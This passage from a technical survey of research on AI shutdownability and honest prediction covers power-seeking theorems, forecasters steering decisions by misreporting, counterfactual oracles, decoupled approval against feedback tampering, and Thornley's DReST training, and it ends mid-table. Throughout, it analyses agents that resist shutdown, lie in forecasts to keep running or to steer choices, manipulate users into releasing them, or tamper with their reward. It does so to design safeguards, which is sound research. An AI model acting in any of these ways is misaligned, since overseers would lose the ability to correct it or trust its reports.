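
*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a theorem that covers a range of decision rules, provided the rule can be retargeted. This means that for each setting of the agent's goal that leads to shutdown, n rearrangements of that goal lead elsewhere, and different starting goals never produce the same rearrangement. At least n times as many settings therefore favour avoiding shutdown as accepting it.

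They prove that the following random rules have this tendency when the outcomes without shutdown contain n copies of the outcomes with it:

- choosing uniformly among tied best outcomes;
- softmax choice, described in the previous section;
- drawing k outcomes at random and taking the best;
- satisficing, which means choosing at random among all outcomes above a threshold;
- quantilizing, or choosing at random from a top fraction of the outcomes.

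A more general theorem covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

The example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: dying, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six arrangements. The table shows the probability of dying under several rules. The figures for two random draws and for uniform choice come from applying the same definitions to the same utilities.

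| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 33% |
| Better of two random draws | 56% | 33% | 11% | 33% |
| Any outcome worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Uniform choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The average is one third in every row because death is one of three outcomes and the rules treat all outcomes alike. Noise makes the agent less responsive to its goal but doesn't change the average. A "tendency" can be very weak here, as the satisficing agent shows. It is as likely to die as to survive in four of the six arrangements, yet it meets the theorem's condition because no arrangement makes death more likely than survival.

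### Random outcomes and random actions

All these rules make one random choice among final outcomes. A stochastic policy draws an action at each decision, which can give very different results. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a dangerous temple, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids immediate death. Far more final outcomes can be reached by climbing down than by the other four actions, so an agent that picks an outcome uniformly at random and then carries out a plan to reach it nearly always climbs down. An agent that instead picks uniformly among the five actions dies immediately four times in five. Applying the theorem to an agent that samples each action, or to a language model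 that samples each token, therefore requires showing separately that the resulting distribution over outcomes meets the theorem's condition.

The theorem also excludes agents that can't be retargeted, such as a rule that always takes the same action. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, is also excluded because it explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, no matter how it is rewarded for collecting items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be easier to retarget, and so more prone to avoid shutdown.

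### What the theorems show about real agents

Developers don't pick reward functions by shuffling rewards among states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that developers try to specify good ones.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the gap by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation in which one action shuts it down. If it can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make it avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once, with the reward for a state it can visit repeatedly.

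The assumptions are strong. The agent must learn a goal, pursue it optimally and value the future highly. All rewards must be non-negative, and the new situation must not lead to any state the agent saw in training. To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks uniformly among the compatible goals. The proof concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't by itself cover an agent that also chooses noisily.

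*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises three objections to using such theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as seeking control over people. An agent could want to keep its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. This objection has less force for corrigibility, because resisting shutdown is already the failure there.

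Another objection is to the theorems' reliance on counting states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man example, splitting death into four outcomes would raise its average probability from one third to two thirds. Either this trick works, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states much as it values shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

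The most important objection for a designer is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In Thorstad's example, a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, Hudson's transformed goal from the previous section adds a reward for accepting correction. Most rearrangements of its rewards might favour resisting, but that is irrelevant to an agent that has learned the goal as written. It becomes relevant if training is imprecise, but a designer would then need to know how likely training is to produce each of the other goals, and these theorems don't provide those probabilities.

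## Scoring predictions about cases that do not occur

A counterfactual objective needs a value for cases that may never happen. Hudson's corrigibility transformation, for example, relies on predictions about refusing updates. A deterministic agent tests only one action each time it decides. Choosing randomly can test the others, but these tests have a downside, and they work only if the wrong party can't foresee them.

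### Actions with probability zero

An agent that learns from experience can value an action by the outcomes that go with it:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action).

If the agent knows that it never takes the action, the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. An intervention such as do(H = 0) avoids this problem, but it needs a causal model, and an agent may have only its own records or program to reason from.

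Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly an agent can go wrong here. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. The trouble comes from the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0."

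1. If the sentence has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The sentence would then be true. Its second half would hold because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any sentence with this property is provable.

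Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It never tries the $10, so no experience corrects its belief that the $10 is worthless. An agent of this type could come to believe in the same way that accepting a shutdown request is worthless.

A little uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Probabilities conditional on going right are then defined, but they describe damaged agents, so the agent expects going right to end badly. Similarly, an agent that shut down only when its hardware failed would learn to associate shutdown with broken hardware.

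One possible way to score predictions about actions the agent would otherwise not take is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If it can, it may treat exploratory and ordinary rounds as different cases and apply nothing it learns in one to the other. One way to prevent this is a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next action.

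ε determines how fast the agent learns. An action that the agent takes only when exploring gets about εN trials in N decisions, so 100 trials take about 10,000 decisions when ε = 0.01.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent, because a rare random action may have different consequences from a policy of taking that action. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as an anomaly. The agent would then learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile, although it would never get the job if it stole as a matter of policy. Operators might likewise forgive one refusal in a thousand as a glitch but replace an agent that refuses every time, so an exploring agent would underestimate the penalty for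 refusing. Interruptions can also bias what an exploring agent learns, as discussed in the later section on trusted behaviour.

### An expert who steers the decision

Even when every conditional prediction has a definite value, the predictor may have a reason to misreport it. Suppose a decision maker asks an expert how likely each of two actions is to succeed and takes the one with the higher forecast. The expert's penalty is the squared error of the forecast for that action. The expert knows that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1.

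- If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- If the expert reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

The expert isn't penalized for lying about A, because nobody sees what A would have done. The lie cuts the decision maker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. An honest forecast of a probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so the expert prefers the action with the more predictable result. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a powerful AI expert with this preference could kill people, because dead people are more predictable than living ones.

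Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010. They proved that when a decision maker consults a single expert and always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes the problem.

The expert may also steer the decision towards an option that others have misjudged. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. That forecast gives an investment in solar energy a 2/3 chance of profit and one in wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but puts solar at 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the money goes to wind, and the expert earns 0 because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert instead claims that wind can't succeed, the money goes to solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for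 correcting the solar forecast.

### Random choice with weighted scores

Chen and colleagues' repair has two parts. The decision maker gives every action a positive probability, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action taken. Write R(a) for the probability of action a and L(a) for the expected squared error of the forecast for it. The expert's expected penalty is then

Σ R(a) × L(a)/R(a) = Σ L(a).

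The probabilities of the actions cancel in the expected penalty, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. An honest expert expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A instead of the honest 0.6 now adds 0.55², which raises the total to about 0.63.

Randomizing without the weights wouldn't be enough, because the honest expert would expect a penalty of about 0.24 and the dishonest one about 0.09, almost the same as before. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions the assistant seldom grades, unless those questions count correspondingly more.

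They also prove that a market gives every expert a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take. Any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. With a single expert there are exceptions, but they are too rare to be of much use.

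*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that experts need only trust that none of the probabilities is zero. The decision maker needs the exact probabilities to compute the weights.

The repair fails if the expert can predict the draw. In 99 rounds out of 100, the expert then knows that the decision maker will take the action with the higher forecast, so understating the forecast for A benefits the expert as it did originally. The decision maker should make the draw after receiving the reports, using a source of randomness that the expert can neither read nor influence.

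The price of the repair depends on the probability of the worse action:

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Largest penalty for an honest expert | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.595 | 81 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.5995 | 810 | 8.1 |

The honest expert's average penalty is 0.33 in every row. As B becomes rarer, the decision maker does better, but the score becomes a noisier measure of the expert's accuracy. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same problem with small probabilities and adds that they expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses.

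Making a bad action rarer delays the damage from testing it but doesn't remove that damage. If each use of the action does 1,000 units of damage, then 20 tests do 20,000 units, whether they take 200 decisions or 20,000. So a designer can set the action's probability by deciding how much damage per decision is tolerable, then checking how long it would take to collect enough tests. If a single use would be a catastrophe, such as releasing an agent that nobody can stop, no positive probability is acceptable. Experts may also doubt that the decision maker would take the action.

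The decision maker could avoid the random draw by paying the expert 1 whenever the chosen action succeeds. The expert then recommends A, which is worth 0.6 to both of them. Chen and colleagues show that a rule of this kind exists for any decision maker who maximizes an expected value. However, such a rule gives the expert no reason to be accurate about B. It also requires the decision maker to say how good each outcome is, and Hudson objects that people often can't do this.

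In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a lender always lends to the borrowers who seem least likely to default. Participants can still have a strict incentive to report honestly because of what they don't yet know when they report. Their uncertainty provides the incentive that a random draw by the decision maker would otherwise provide.

Randomizing doesn't solve the problem if the expert cares about the decision itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes this point about agents with an intrinsic stake, and an AI that predicts the results of its own shutdown may be one of them. Suppose it knows that continuing would succeed with probability 0.1 and shutting down with probability 0.6, and that the option with the higher forecast is chosen 99 times in 100. It could report about 0.35 for both, with continuing slightly ahead. This would raise its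 expected penalty by 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and its chance of continuing by 0.98. The AI therefore gains by lying if it values continuing at more than about 0.13 in units of score. Multiplying all penalties by 100 raises that threshold to about 13, but the designer still has to know how much the AI values continuing.

### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's alternative lets the decision maker always take the best action. It uses at least two predictors and scores each one by its accuracy on the action taken, minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision maker is optimistic, meaning it judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action whose forecast is best.

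Steering towards a predictable action no longer helps, because it makes every predictor's task easier and leaves the differences unchanged. With two predictors, squared error and the earlier numbers:

- If both are honest, the decision maker takes A and both score 0.
- If both report 0.05 for A, the decision maker takes B and both score 0. But either of them could switch to an honest 0.6 for A. The decision maker would then take A, and the honest predictor would win by 0.55², or about 0.30.
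- If one reports 0.9 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the other wins by 0.8² = 0.64 with an honest forecast.

A set of reports is an equilibrium if no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about that action. A second theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Hudson concludes that honesty of this kind is unlikely to arise by accident in AI training.

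Forecasts for the other actions don't enter the score, so predictors have no incentive to lie about them but also little incentive to make them accurate. A decision maker who wants those forecasts can choose among actions at random, and competition between the predictors makes this safer than under Chen and colleagues' rule. Hudson proves that, under some regularity conditions, the decision maker can give catastrophic actions probability zero and still get honest forecasts for every action with positive probability. For example, the decision maker could take the best action with probability 0.95 and a harmless second choice with probability 0.05.

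Hudson also describes a rule that gives strict incentives for all actions without randomizing. Under this rule, the decision maker takes an action that the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. The predictors never disagree in equilibrium, but in practice small errors would make them disagree constantly, and the decision maker would choose actions without regard to which is best.

These theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. When one knows more than the other, it can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose B's true chance of success is 0.55, but only the first predictor knows this and the second reports 0.1. Both report 0.6 for A. If the first reports honestly, the decision maker takes A and both score 0. If it reports 0.61 for B, the decision maker takes B, and the first predictor wins by about 0.2 because its exaggeration is much smaller than the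 second's error. Hudson leaves the case of predictors with different information to future theoretical work.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks learned to predict outcomes, and the training process accounted for how each forecast affected the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about whichever action was taken, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also stopped networks from steering the decision after they had learned to do so, and it worked fastest when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

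The simulated decision maker chose by softmax, so it could take any action. The main experiment therefore didn't test the theorem about a decision maker that always takes the best action. In a further check, the decision maker could take only actions of above-median value, and the results were similar.

### An oracle that is scored when nobody reads its answer

A prediction can also change the world directly. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People act on its answers, so it could give an answer that makes itself come true or persuades users to release the oracle.

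In their experiment, an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the oracle publishes a forecast o for a company that would otherwise have made F₀, the company makes

0.7 × F₀ + 0.6 × o.

If the designer rewarded the oracle for the accuracy of its published forecasts, its best answer for a company with F₀ = 6 would be 10.5, because the company would then make exactly 10.5. Readers would learn little from that forecast about how the company was doing beforehand.

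Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by means of a random event E, the erasure. The designer sets its probability, and two things can happen after the oracle answers:

- If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of the quantity F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

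The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, E(F | E). Nobody reads the answer if an erasure happens, so the answer can't affect F. The oracle also gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because its episode ends before they read its answer.

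For the company above, the oracle answers 6, and after publication the company makes 7.8. In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. Users have to work out for themselves how publication will change the result.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, the actual one and one where nobody reads the oracle's answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

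All this depends on the draw being random and unpredictable. If erasures never happen, the reward is always 0, so harmful answers score as well as any others. If erasures always happen, the answers are honest but nobody sees them. An oracle that can predict the draw has a reason to be accurate only when it knows that nobody will read the answer, so people see only answers that the reward doesn't constrain.

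The erasure must also be independent of what the oracle is predicting. If erasures happened only during power cuts, for instance, the oracle would predict profits during power cuts. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

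In theory, any erasure probability above zero will do, because it multiplies the expected reward of every answer by the same factor. In practice there are two reasons not to make it too small:

- The oracle learns only from erased answers. With a probability of 0.01, it takes 10,000 questions to produce 100 scored answers.
- A small probability makes the incentive for accuracy weak. Suppose a good answer improves the score by 4. With an erasure probability of 0.001, it adds only 0.004 to the expected reward. If a flaw in the system gave the oracle even a 1 per cent chance of earning a reward of 1 from people who read its answer, that would matter more.

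A high probability of erasure wastes more answers, and people must more often act without advice while the automatic system still measures the result. For example, the oracle's prediction about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so users always get an answer. But no real erasures supply data, so the accuracy of the answers depends on how well the model describes a world in which nobody reads them.

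### Judging one action while taking another

A designer can also separate the action that earns feedback from the action that affects the world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own feedback. A supervisor scores actions by how good their long-term consequences would be, and the agent learns to take the action with the highest score. The agent may instead learn to corrupt the score, for example by pressing a button that raises it.

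In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. The feedback then makes the agent more or less likely to choose the query action in future.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the desired action has a true approval of 1. The other has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. Suppose the agent currently takes each half the time:

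| | Average feedback for the desired action | Average feedback for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Feedback on an independent query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary feedback, tampering looks better than the desired action by 9. With an independent query, tampering still inflates the feedback half the time, but it inflates both queries equally, so the desired action still looks better by 1.

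The proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly, uses the same cancellation. Let k be the query and c the corruption caused by the action taken. Corruption adds c × ∇log π(k|s) to the update, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Because k and c are independent, the average of this term is the average of c times the average of ∇log π(k|s). The second average is always zero because the probabilities must add up to one, so tampering does not change the expected update.

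If the query always equals the action taken, the method becomes ordinary approval training and the incentive to tamper returns. Partial dependence can also bring it back. Suppose the query copies the action with probability ρ and is an independent draw otherwise. Tampering then gains 10ρ relative to the desired action, so it looks better when ρ exceeds 0.1. Accidentally using the same random seed for both draws would make ρ = 1.

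A deterministic policy has the same problem, because both draws always give the same action. Uesato and colleagues' second algorithm deals with this by setting the probabilities of queries separately from those of actions. It is a form of Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent takes random actions less often as training goes on, but the probability of asking about any given action never falls below a fixed minimum.

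Asking about a terrible action doesn't require anyone to take it, which is an advantage over the decision maker's lottery. The floor on each query's probability can therefore be fairly high. The main drawbacks of a high floor are that it takes more of the supervisor's time and slows learning about the actions that matter most. A floor that is too low makes the learning noisy, because the algorithm weights each answer by the inverse of the query's probability, much as Chen and colleagues weight their scores.

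The weights are essential because, although the two draws are independent given the current policy, the policy changes during training. In periods when the agent often tampers, its queries are also often about tampering, so over the whole of training these queries coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action example 100 times with each version of Q-learning. With the weights, the agent preferred the desired action for more than 80 per cent of the steps in 98 runs. This happened in 15 runs without the weights and in none with ordinary approval training.

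They also trained agents in a three-dimensional simulation where the task is to collect apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push:

| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without weights | 19% | 10.2 |
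| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough measure of how often they are moved by accident. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval, which removes any reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling accounted for the rest. Each figure averages only two training runs, although Uesato and colleagues report little variation between runs for the approval methods.

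The guarantee assumes that tampering changes the feedback for every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good, which would raise the score only for queries about persuasion. They suggest that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare enough. In the two-action example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, those queries score 10p on average, compared with 1 for the desired action. The desired action scores higher as long as p is below 0.1, but an agent that starts above that level learns to tamper more.

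Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge an action that the agent didn't take and so predict consequences that nobody will observe.

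## Training an agent to randomize over when it is shut down

In the previous section, the designer used random draws to get honest predictions and unbiased feedback. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training the agent itself to choose at random between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. The aim is an agent that won't give up anything to change when it shuts down. A deterministic agent can't meet the proposal's central condition, so the safety argument depends on randomization.

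### Why a preference leads to resistance

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself, and its choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed. In the button example from the section on ties, the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 0, so without a correction it prevents people from pressing the button. If the two values were swapped, it would press the button itself.

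According to Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably cause a press. Thornley also shows that agents will often do this even when it means giving up something they value, and that more patient agents will give up more.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. Four concern the agent's preferences between options:

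- They don't depend on what else is on offer.
- They are transitive.
- They favour a higher chance of the better outcome.
- They don't change when probability moves between outcomes that the agent values equally.

The other two are that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices and that it doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad disputes that the last assumption is relevant once people have asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about their wishes would mind ignoring the request, and even one that doesn't mind could take the request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Thornley replies that developers may fail to train either attitude reliably, and the proposal is meant as a backstop for that case.

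### A lack of preference that survives improvements

The theorem leaves an escape, because it doesn't cover an agent with no preference between the outcomes. An exact tie would be enough, but as with the indifference methods, a slight improvement to either outcome can break it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore looks for a lack of preference that no improvement can break. The paper defines preference by behaviour:

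- An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered only those two.
- An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if it would choose between them at random.

By this definition, an agent that picks X 99 times in 100 lacks a preference between X and Y, while an agent with a deterministic policy always prefers one of them.

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Suppose such an agent makes money for its user. It always chooses $4 rather than $3 when both trajectories have the same length. But it chooses at random between making $3 in one step and making $4 in two, and would still do so if the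 $4 were $4 million.

No single utility scale can describe this agent, because the $3 trajectory would have to be worth the same as both two-step trajectories, although the agent prefers one of those to the other. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that an agent needs incomplete preferences to be both useful and safe. Such an agent must spend resources to improve what happens while the button stays unpressed but spend nothing to move between the pressed and unpressed cases, and no complete ranking of outcomes produces both behaviours.

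### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lifetimes would not resist shutdown half the time, because outside training it never chooses between lifetimes of certain length. Whether it allows or resists shutdown, it may stop early or late, so the same lengths are possible under both options. Thornley argues that the agent chooses deterministically between such options.

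In Thornley's example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | probability 0.9, 1 paperclip | probability 0.1, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | probability 0.1, 0 paperclips | probability 0.9, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent always allows it. Resisting would only raise the chance of a later shutdown, and the neutral agent won't give up any paperclips for that.

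The derivation has four steps, each with assumptions of its own:

1. *From trajectories to lotteries.* A lottery is an option with uncertain results. The agent must not prefer one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Its preferences must not run in a circle. If it has any preference between lotteries whose supports overlap only partly, it must have one in the clearest cases. It then has preferences only between lotteries with the same support of lengths.
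2. *To Neutrality.* An agent that lacks a preference between several results must refuse to pay to shift probability among them. Thornley compares it to a customer who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, and so won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. The agent therefore never pays to change the odds of different lengths.
3. *To accepting shutdown.* The agent must never choose an option if it prefers another one on offer. Resisting must also be costly, meaning that for every way to resist there is a way to allow shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one.
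4. *To Neutrality+.* Neutrality is silent when one option is better at a short length and the other at a long one. To settle such cases, the agent must obey the standard axioms of expected utility within each length, which gives it a utility function u for that length. Training fixes the exchange rate between these functions. The agent's preferences must be transitive, and swapping part of a lottery for an equally good part with the same odds of each length must leave it indifferent.

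The result is that the agent always chooses X over Y when

Σ u(X | length) > Σ u(Y | length),

where the sums run over the lengths that both options make possible, and u(X | length) is the expected utility of X given that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. In the paperclip example, allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down, although its actual beliefs may be accurate.

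Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can either earn $1 at the first step or wait and earn $3 at the second. Across the two possible trajectory lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It will also pay to avoid accidents. Trajectory length counts only the steps before a shutdown signal, so being hit by a car lowers a robot's utility without shortening its trajectory.

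The condition about support matters because an agent certain that resisting would rule out early shutdown would face two options with different supports. It would then lack a preference between them and would sometimes resist. Thornley argues that a competent agent never becomes certain of this, because an agent that gives a trajectory length probability zero could never change its mind, whatever evidence it saw. The argument would not cover a trained network that treats a one-in-a-billion chance as zero.

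The agent may also be able to resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, it might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

A harder case is one where surviving after resistance would be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose this evidence raises the late-shutdown figure for resisting from 2 to 10. With equal exchange rates, resisting scores 10 and not resisting scores 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make almost no effort. In a numerical version, its resistance raises the chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

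### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents towards POST with DReST, the reward function mentioned in the background section. Its full name is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

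Here λ is a discount between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as now, and k is the number of lengths available. The most the agent could collect at its chosen length is m, so collecting that maximum earns 1 before the discount, whatever the length. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent would have chosen each length if it had spread its choices evenly. The reward for choosing a length is lower if the agent has chosen it more often than that, and higher if it has chosen it less often.

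Take two lengths, λ = 0.9, two rounds and an agent that always collects everything available. The first round pays 1. The second pays 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if the agent repeats its length, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.054, if it switches. The total depends on how the agent chooses:

| How the agent chooses its length | Average total |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 |
| Random each round, 90–10 | 1.968 |
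| Random each round, 70–30 | 1.993 |
| Random each round, 50–50 | 2.001 |
| Remembers its first choice and switches | 2.054 |

The last row shows why the agent mustn't remember its earlier choices. With a memory, it could alternate deterministically between the lengths and earn more than any random policy. Thornley and colleagues therefore deliberately make the rounds indistinguishable to the agent, because this forgetfulness can make a random policy optimal. DReST rewards choosing a length at random in each round, since a mixed policy would repeat the same length every time and earn only 1.949.

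The incentive is small over two rounds but grows with the number of rounds. Over 32 rounds with the same discount, always repeating the same choice earns about 15.9, while choosing at random with equal probability earns about 32.7.

Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each available length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each. This holds for all optimal policies, so it doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. They avoid training methods that learn a value for each action, since standard versions can't learn a stochastic policy. Converting the learned values into probabilities with a softmax wouldn't be enough, because the agent would still have a noticeable chance of taking actions it should never take.

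### Experiments

Two scores measure success. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths, about 0.47 for a 90–10 choice and 0 for a fixed one.

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents that stored a separate policy entry for each situation. In their main gridworld, shutdown comes after four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that delays it by four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does. Each agent trained for 131,072 rounds, in series of 64. The agents learned to be useful and neutral, and needed few extra rounds to become effective at collecting coins. The team repeated the training in eight other gridworlds, but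 didn't test whether an agent trained in some worlds would behave the same way in new ones.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this with neural networks. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins, using two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained agents on 976 small gridworlds, chose settings on another 96 and tested on 200 more. No test world was a rotated or reflected copy of a training world.

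They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task. Each prompt offers five options, such as pressing the delay button and taking the more valuable coin. The 1,000 test prompts use the same format with larger coin values. The average test scores over five training runs were:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
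| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
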